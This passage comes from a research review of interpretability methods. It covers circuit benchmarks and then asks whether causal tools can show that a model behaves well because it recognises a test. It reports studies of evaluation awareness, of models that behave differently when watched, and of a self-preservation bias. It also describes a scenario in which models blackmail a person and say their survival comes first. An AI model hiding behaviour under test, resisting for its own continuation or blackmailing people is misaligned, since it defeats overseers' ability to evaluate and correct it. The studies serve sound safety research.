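| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |

The regression also reported the fewest false connections, and most of its errors were missed connections. This is encouraging for observational methods, although the regression didn't have to infer direction, because the order of the layers determined it.

However, compiled models may be too easy a test of what matters most here, which is how methods handle interactions between components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interaction effects, the part of a component's effect that depends on the rest of the model, in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input they tested. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

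This follows from how Tracr arranges the residual stream, where each variable has its own dimensions and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one variable therefore affects only the operations that use it. An interaction can arise only when one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the prompts, such as when it compares two counts. Otherwise, the separate effects add up.

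A method that tests components one at a time could therefore get a perfect score on most of these programs, even though it would miss every backup head in GPT-2. The measurements were made on compiled programs. Models trained to follow a known circuit may have more interactions, so anyone using them as a test should measure the interactions first.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a public benchmark with a private test set. It covers four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and four language models. The circuits in these models aren't known, so the benchmark scores how well a proposed circuit works alone. It replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a second prompt and calculates

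faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" means that every component has been replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

Each method ranks the connections, and the benchmark tests circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might have twice the full model's logit difference, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

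Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to solve IOI with a known circuit. On this model, a method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, IOI (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, IOI (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
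| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG with varying inputs performed best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because they could only run exact patching on fewer examples and because it tests each connection separately. Separate testing can't be the whole explanation, because EAP also scores connections separately and did much better.

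The information flow routes method includes a connection when one component's output closely resembles another's input, so it needs no interventions. It matched one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but did far worse on the two real models. A good score on a single artificial circuit is therefore weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

The tests on real models have a different bias. They judge circuits by patching, and circuits found with the same kind of patching did best. On GPT-2 Small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with activations from a second prompt and 0.28 with average activations (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the first version was closer to the test. A method from neuroscience would face the same disadvantage as the second version.

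### Later results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. Averaging the scores of four existing methods gave the highest CPR, reaching 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 Small. Another team did well on CMD by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the prompts.

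The averaging method also had a CMD of 0.03 on the same task, but the two scores must come from different circuits. If faithfulness averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. A method can therefore lead on both measures without having found one circuit that is good by both.

Many methods now have a CMD between 0.01 and 0.03 on IOI, which makes them hard to tell apart by this score. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports another method that scores about as well as EAP and EAP-IG.

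*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) presents JuntaLearner, a method for measuring joint effects. It patches sets of heads together and learns which sets have the largest effect, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. It can also hold some later heads at their normal outputs so that they can't compensate. In the IOI circuit, ordinary noising gives the backup name movers a larger effect than the name movers (0.74 versus 0.14). Holding later heads fixed reverses the order (0.60 for the backup name movers versus 1.16 for the name movers).

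They also introduce two scores. "Kill" is the effect of patching the circuit divided by the effect of patching every candidate component. "Net" is the kill score on the circuit's own task minus the average damage to other tasks, with negative values counted as zero. For example, if a circuit has a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2 on four others, the average damage is 0.15 and the net score is 0.75. The net score would expose the language-model equivalent of a Donkey Kong transistor, a component that seems specific to one task only because nobody tested it on others.

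On held-out prompts from five tasks in three models, JuntaLearner beat EAP-IG and a recent method called MAttr on both scores, and did at least as well as patching each head exactly. On MIB's public test data, it also beat MAttr's published circuits on the kill, net and CMD scores. JuntaLearner is therefore a harder baseline for the neuroscience methods to beat than ordinary patching.

### How stable are the circuits?

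A method should also give similar answers when researchers change details that should not matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite two papers that found that results varied widely across types of ablation, sets of prompts and samples of data. One is a 2024 paper by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, whose title states that circuit faithfulness metrics "are not robust". The other is *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard.

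The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, the automated search that tests connections by patching them. When both kept the same number of connections, ACDC's circuits retained 79–99% of the original accuracy in the four larger models, while EAP-IG's retained 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to perform comparably. EAP-IG's lead on MIB, which averages over many circuit sizes, evidently doesn't extend to every size.

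Scores against hand-found circuits vary too. *IBCircuit* (2026), which uses information theory to choose components, beat earlier methods at recovering the IOI circuit but did worse than ACDC on the greater-than task. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) recovered 97.5% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its connections.

Randomness between runs seems to be a smaller problem, at least on artificial models. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, each of the three methods made the same number of errors in all three trials on 11 of 16 synthetic cases.

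Two circuits can also contain different connections and still work equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits separately for different groups of inputs, but the circuits had no consistent advantage on the groups they came from. Comparing what each circuit predicts would be more informative than comparing lists of connections, which would exaggerate how much such circuits disagree.

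### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested the neuroscience methods and patching on the same predictions about a language model. A fair test could work as follows:

1. Choose some trained models with known circuits, including redundant components and components that work only together, and a real model such as GPT-2 Small.
2. Give every method the same amount of computation. For example, 14,400 forward passes could pay for patching each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads on 100 prompts, or for recording 14,400 prompts without intervening.
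3. Have each method predict how the logit difference will change when researchers patch single heads, pairs and larger groups on new prompts. Methods whose results are in bits could use a small shared set of interventions to convert them to logits.
4. Carry out those interventions and report the errors separately for each group size.
5. Count false connections in the known circuits, and connections that the wiring makes impossible in the real model.

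The simplest way to predict a group's effect is to add up its members' separate effects, but this can be far off. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the IOI circuit and patching all the other heads lower the logit difference by a total of 6.19 when done separately, but by only 3.68 when done together.

A neuroscience method would be useful if it predicted such joint effects more accurately than this sum, and more accurately than JuntaLearner or patching a sample of pairs with the same amount of computation. Better predictions for single heads alone would not be enough, because researchers can already measure those effects directly.

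A more modest success would be to identify which pairs are worth patching. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads. With 1,000 forward passes for one prompt, a researcher could patch every head once and then patch 856 pairs, about 8% of the total. If 100 pairs had strong interactions, a random choice would find about eight of them. A synergy score that found 40 would be valuable even if it couldn't predict the size of any effect. It would also have to outperform simple rules, such as choosing the heads with the largest individual effects or pairs from the same layers.

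The test would still favour interventions in one respect. Patching many heads at once may produce states that no prompt would, and a method based on recordings has no data on those states. If such a method predicted pairs of heads well and failed only on large groups, that could be why. But if it couldn't predict pairs patched with activations from very similar prompts, or reported impossible connections about as often as possible ones, there would be little reason to use it alongside patching.

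## Do these methods make causal claims about safety-relevant behaviour more trustworthy?

Suppose a language model refuses every harmful request in a safety test, and a researcher concludes that it did so because it recognised the test. If the researcher is right, the refusals are poor evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use. Evaluators already face this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess an advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

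A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, as Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They cite figures from Anthropic's system card (safety report) on Claude Opus 4.6, for which the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test. The detection rate was 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6, but the rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

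### Four claims in one sentence

The researcher's conclusion combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use | Someone can predict from the activations which is which |
| Control | Changing this information changes how well the model behaves | An intervention on the activations |
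| Use | This information is what makes the model behave well on ordinary test prompts | Behaviour gets worse when the researcher removes the information from those prompts |
| Generality | The same is true of tests that nobody has tried yet | The result holds on new kinds of prompt |

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example to explain what different kinds of evidence can support. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may play no part in producing it. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't follow that they are *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

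Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. Joshi's team judged a claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the result doesn't mean that half of the findings are wrong.

They also consider counterfactual claims about single cases largely unverifiable at present. This seems too pessimistic for a single component, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with that component's output overwritten. But it does apply to the example, because "if the model had not recognised the test" doesn't specify which activations would differ, or what their values would be.

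### Presence: reading test recognition from activations

Researchers usually use a linear probe, which scores activations along one direction, to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They report the probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. Heidari and colleagues built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described an evaluation or a real user, then tried it on prompts from an honesty benchmark and from real conversations. The AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7 in all six models they studied.

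A probe like this may be detecting format rather than testing, because benchmarks often use a fixed format, such as multiple choice, and real users rarely do. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, then rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the test prompts written as conversation. After training on test prompts and ordinary requests in both formats, it mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly labelled all the conversational tests.

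The improved probe's results are not conclusive either. Opening lines from a dialogue dataset stood in for real conversational tests, and the held-out prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to tell the datasets apart.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows which prompts a model has recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to label these prompts by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model began to reason, using ten linear probes, the Jacobian Lens (which translates activations into words) and Activation Oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). Across four benchmarks, the best version of each had a median AUROC of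 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively. On one benchmark, none was clearly better than guessing.

The section sign is an imperfect label. It appears mostly on exam-like questions, including 99.7% of prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, but on only 5.0% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On safety benchmarks, the original model sometimes wrote that someone might be testing its behaviour, and the sign doesn't track those remarks, so the model may recognise some safety tests without producing the sign.

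### Control: readable information that does nothing

Even an accurate probe may not give researchers any control over the model. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. In every model, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first point, step 1,000, onward. Xun then added each probe's direction to the model's activations and measured the change in the answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within the range that random directions of the same size produced, and adding larger amounts of the probe's direction didn't help.

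In four of the other five combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, the change moved the answer the wrong way. Xun interprets this as early "backfire", but the evidence is weak because chance alone would put about two of 48 combinations outside the range. The directions still had no detectable effect at the end of training in any of the six models, although the paper's subtitle is that representations "become readable before they become causal". The experiment shows that information can be readable without giving any detectable control.

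The tasks were simple contrasts between answers and involved no safety-relevant behaviour. The measurements were also less sensitive in the larger models. The same pattern appeared more weakly in a replication on two OLMo-2 models.

The reverse also happens. A direction can change behaviour without predicting it, as two of the studies of test recognition found.

| Study | What the direction predicts | What adding the direction does |
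|---|---|---|
| Xun | The right answer, almost perfectly | Almost nothing |
| Donnelly and colleagues | The section sign, no better than guessing (median AUROC 0.485) | Raises the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8% |
| Heidari and colleagues | Whether a prompt is a test, but hardly at all whether the model will mention it | Makes three of four models mention tests more |

One possible reason is that steering pushes the model into a state it doesn't reach by itself. Another is that the steering direction affects many things at once. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an attempt to steer two models towards claiming consciousness. Steering raised their agreement that they had feelings, but also raised their agreement that they held a passport by almost the same amount, so the study drew no conclusion about mechanism. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative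 Misalignment* (2026) found a similar problem in GPT-OSS-20b, where steering with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) increased test recognition about as much as steering with features related to scheming.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested whether steering changes how safely a model behaves, which is the question most relevant to the example. They added a test-recognition direction at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and gave the model 200 harmful requests. The share of requests that succeeded changed by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. This is good evidence that steering controls the behaviour, but the effect is the opposite of what the example predicts. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model less safe, and steering towards "deployment" made it safer.

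Telling models about a test had the opposite effect. Across 35 models, adding that a grader would assess the response reduced compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 percentage points on average. Mentioning evaluation in the prompt was evidently not equivalent to steering along the "evaluation" direction in the activations. That direction may partly represent the idea that the situation isn't real, since calling a request hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points.

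### Use: does recognition drive the good behaviour?

To show that the model uses its recognition of a test, a researcher has to remove that recognition where it arises naturally and see whether behaviour gets worse. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this because models that recognise a test might hide a tendency to protect themselves. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the measured rate of self-preservation fell from 33.2% whether steering suppressed recognition or increased it, to 22.4% in one direction and 27.0% in the other. Because both directions lowered the rate, the disturbance from steering may itself be responsible. The study also warns that this model's results vary a lot, so they do little to settle whether recognition was hiding such a tendency.

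Redundancy can also hide a real cause. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, looked for features in GPT-2 Small that respond to particular names in the IOI task. Removing a single feature lowered the logit for its name by 0.7 relative to the other name, so these features do affect the output. But the model was still correct on 98% of prompts after 15 of them were removed together. Those 15 features account for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so other features could carry the same information. If test recognition is equally redundant, a researcher could remove every feature they had identified, see little change in behaviour, and wrongly conclude that recognition does not affect it.

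Munigety also found that features which distinguished names more sharply tended to have weaker effects on the answer (a correlation of −0.56). Choosing the most selective features is therefore a poor way to find the ones the model relies on.

### Generality: the signal can outlast its effect

A feature that a monitor tracks may still respond on new prompts but no longer cause the behaviour. When Munigety reworded the IOI prompts, patching name mover 9.9 still recovered 96% of the logit difference, compared with 102% before. The name features also still responded to their names, but removing them had much less effect on the answer, a change that a monitor checking only their responses would have missed.

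Test recognition may not be a single ability. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of it across 37 models and found that only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. Models that were better at identifying tests were less affected by the framing of harmful requests. The probe results had no significant relationship with how well a model identified tests when asked. We therefore can't assume that a claim that holds for one measure also holds for another.

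### What written reasoning can show

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering. If a model writes "this looks like a test" and then refuses, the sentence appears to explain the refusal. Researchers can check whether it does by changing the text.

*Thought Anchors* applied resampling to 20 solutions to difficult maths problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which averaged 144 sentences each. In resampling, the model rewrites a sentence and continues from there, and the paper used 100 continuations for each sentence. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the final answer more than sentences in which it did calculations. When the model was instead forced to answer early, calculations mattered most, because this method misses a plan whose benefit comes later.

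*Thought Anchors* also blocked later sentences from attending to an earlier one and measured how much the predicted words in those later sentences changed. This is meant to isolate direct influence, whereas resampling also includes all indirect influence. The two measures had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, but two researchers using different methods would often pick different sentences as important.

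*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a safety scenario in which models can blackmail someone by threatening to reveal an affair. The models sometimes write that their own survival comes first. A model can repeat an idea after a researcher deletes it, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, which took about one to four attempts for sentences about self-preservation. Removing these sentences had a negligible effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

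Macar and colleagues' evidence supports the conclusion that *writing about* self-preservation doesn't meaningfully drive the blackmail, but not their broader inference that self-preservation itself doesn't. The prompt and earlier reasoning remain after the sentence is deleted, so the model could respond to the same motive without stating it. Likewise, deleting "this looks like a test" doesn't prevent the model from recognising the test from the remaining context.

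Inserted text can be off-distribution, just as activations can. Macar and colleagues added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns to the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect on blackmail, while sentences the model produced at that point sometimes eliminated it. Handwritten text may therefore have a weak effect simply because it is unnatural for the model.

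Information can also influence the reasoning without appearing in any one sentence. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied more and more of it into a prompt without the hint. The model became gradually more likely to choose the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. If a model recognises that it is being tested, this could affect its reasoning in the same gradual way, and researchers looking for a single decisive sentence would not find one.

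A model may write its reasoning steps after it has decided on an answer. In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a model gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.97 after the first step. It then wrote ten more steps, all arithmetically correct, which changed this probability by at most 0.03. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) attributes the small effect of removing many steps to redundancy inside the model.

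In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a small model on worked arithmetic, where they knew how the steps should depend on one another. They designed a test that blocks attention between steps, to see whether losing a necessary step does more harm than losing an irrelevant one. The model first learned the written procedure, then became able to retrieve intermediate results without calculating them step by step. A step may therefore stay in the text after the model no longer needs it.

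Deleting reasoning text also gives the model fewer tokens to compute with. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a strong test of the text's influence must keep the amount of computation fixed. To connect the text to internal causes, a researcher also has to intervene on the activations, as *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) does at individual reasoning tokens.

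### What the borrowed methods add

The table compares what each method from the earlier sections could add to patching as evidence for the example.

| Method | What it could add | What it leaves unresolved | New source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granger causality and transfer entropy | Presence: candidate links on ordinary prompts, without creating unnatural states | Control and use | Common input, such as the format of the prompt |
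| Information decomposition | Presence: which components duplicate the information or carry it jointly | Control and use | Results depend on how the researcher defines redundancy |
| Interventional information flow | Control: the effect of many replacement values, in a common unit | Use, because the replacements may be unnatural | An average in bits hides the direction of an effect and can hide rare ones |
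| Fitted causal models | Use and generality: one explanation of several prompts, which new interventions can test | Whether a better explanation exists outside the set compared | The winning model may still fit badly |
| Dose curves and joint lesions | Control and use: whether the effect is gradual, and whether backups hide it | Generality | Removing many components may create very unusual states |

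Dose curves and joint lesions would help most. If recognising a test makes the model behave well, a dose curve should show behaviour getting gradually worse as the recognition is weakened, but not as it is strengthened. The self-preservation experiment would have failed this check. Joint lesions could show whether a null result is due to backup components.

Transfer entropy could make causal claims less trustworthy if researchers treated it as evidence that a model uses a direction. A multiple-choice format, for example, could be a common input that both activates the "test" direction and leaves the model little room to write anything harmful.

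These methods measure how one part of a model influences another, so they cannot establish whether a direction represents a test, a multiple-choice format or the idea that a situation is hypothetical. The studies of test recognition were often weakest in identifying what a part represents. Better measurements of influence will not correct a wrong label, and may make it look more credible. Correcting it requires better prompts and more controls, which researchers can already use with ordinary patching.

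### Why safety-relevant behaviour is harder to study

Most of the methods were developed on behaviour that occurs on nearly every prompt, but dangerous behaviour may be rare. Measurements in bits are then very small, because the entropy of a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 is only about 0.0015 bits. Researchers can collect or construct prompts that produce the behaviour more often, but they then have to show that it has the same cause in ordinary use.

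Patching also needs two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, and such pairs are hard to write for test recognition. Donnelly and colleagues tried two seemingly equivalent statements. Telling the model that it was *not* being evaluated reduced the section sign on MMLU questions from 99.7% to 0.1%, but telling it that it was in deployment reduced the sign only to 98.3%, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. A patching study could reach opposite conclusions depending on which statement it used.

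The name in an IOI sentence is a single token, whereas blackmail takes a whole message, and the decision to blackmail may develop over many sentences. Because the model's output is partly random, the researcher needs many continuations, and a person or another model has to judge each one. At 100 continuations per sentence, a piece of reasoning with 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations before the researcher patches any components.

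The most dangerous mistake is to conclude that an unsafe model is safe. Suppose a researcher suppresses a model's ability to recognise tests, sees no harmful behaviour on 200 prompts, and declares the model safe. The true rate of harmful behaviour could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The intervention may also have failed to remove the information the model uses to recognise tests, or other components may have replaced that information.

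A false alarm usually does much less harm than a false all-clear, and this should affect how much evidence each conclusion needs. Munigety shows how to account for this difference when choosing a monitor, using an invented customer-service system in which a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42. One missed error is as bad as about 119 false alarms in that system. For a dangerous model, nobody can reliably quantify the harm from a miss, so a null result should need stronger evidence than in ordinary research.

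### What a careful report should contain

Nayan and colleagues recommend checking prompt pairs for equivalent meaning, including harmless control tasks, and testing across formats. They also want intervention results to come with random-direction controls and a check that the model's ordinary abilities survive. Combined with the other problems above, this suggests the following standard for a report that a model behaves well because it has recognised a test:

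1. Define the behaviour, how the researchers scored it, and which of the four claims they are making. State which analyses they planned in advance and how many they ran.
2. Show the prompt pairs. Vary the context (test or ordinary use) separately from the format, and try more than one way of telling the model which context it is in.
3. Report how well the activations predict the context in formats that the training data did not include, compared with random directions.
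4. Report the effect on behaviour at several doses in both directions. Include random directions of the same size, an unrelated behaviour that should not change, and a measure of how far the altered activations are from natural ones.
5. Remove the information from prompts on which the model seems to recognise a test without being told. Report noising and denoising separately, then remove likely backups at the same time.
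6. Repeat the intervention, and not just the prediction, on new kinds of test.
7. If the model wrote out its reasoning, report the effects of changing the text and of changing the activations separately.
8. For any null result, give the number of prompts and the smallest effect the experiment could have detected.

Researchers who complete only the first four steps could report that "a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use affects refusal on these prompts". They would also need the fifth step to say that the model refused *because* it recognised a test, and the sixth step to expect the same on other tests.
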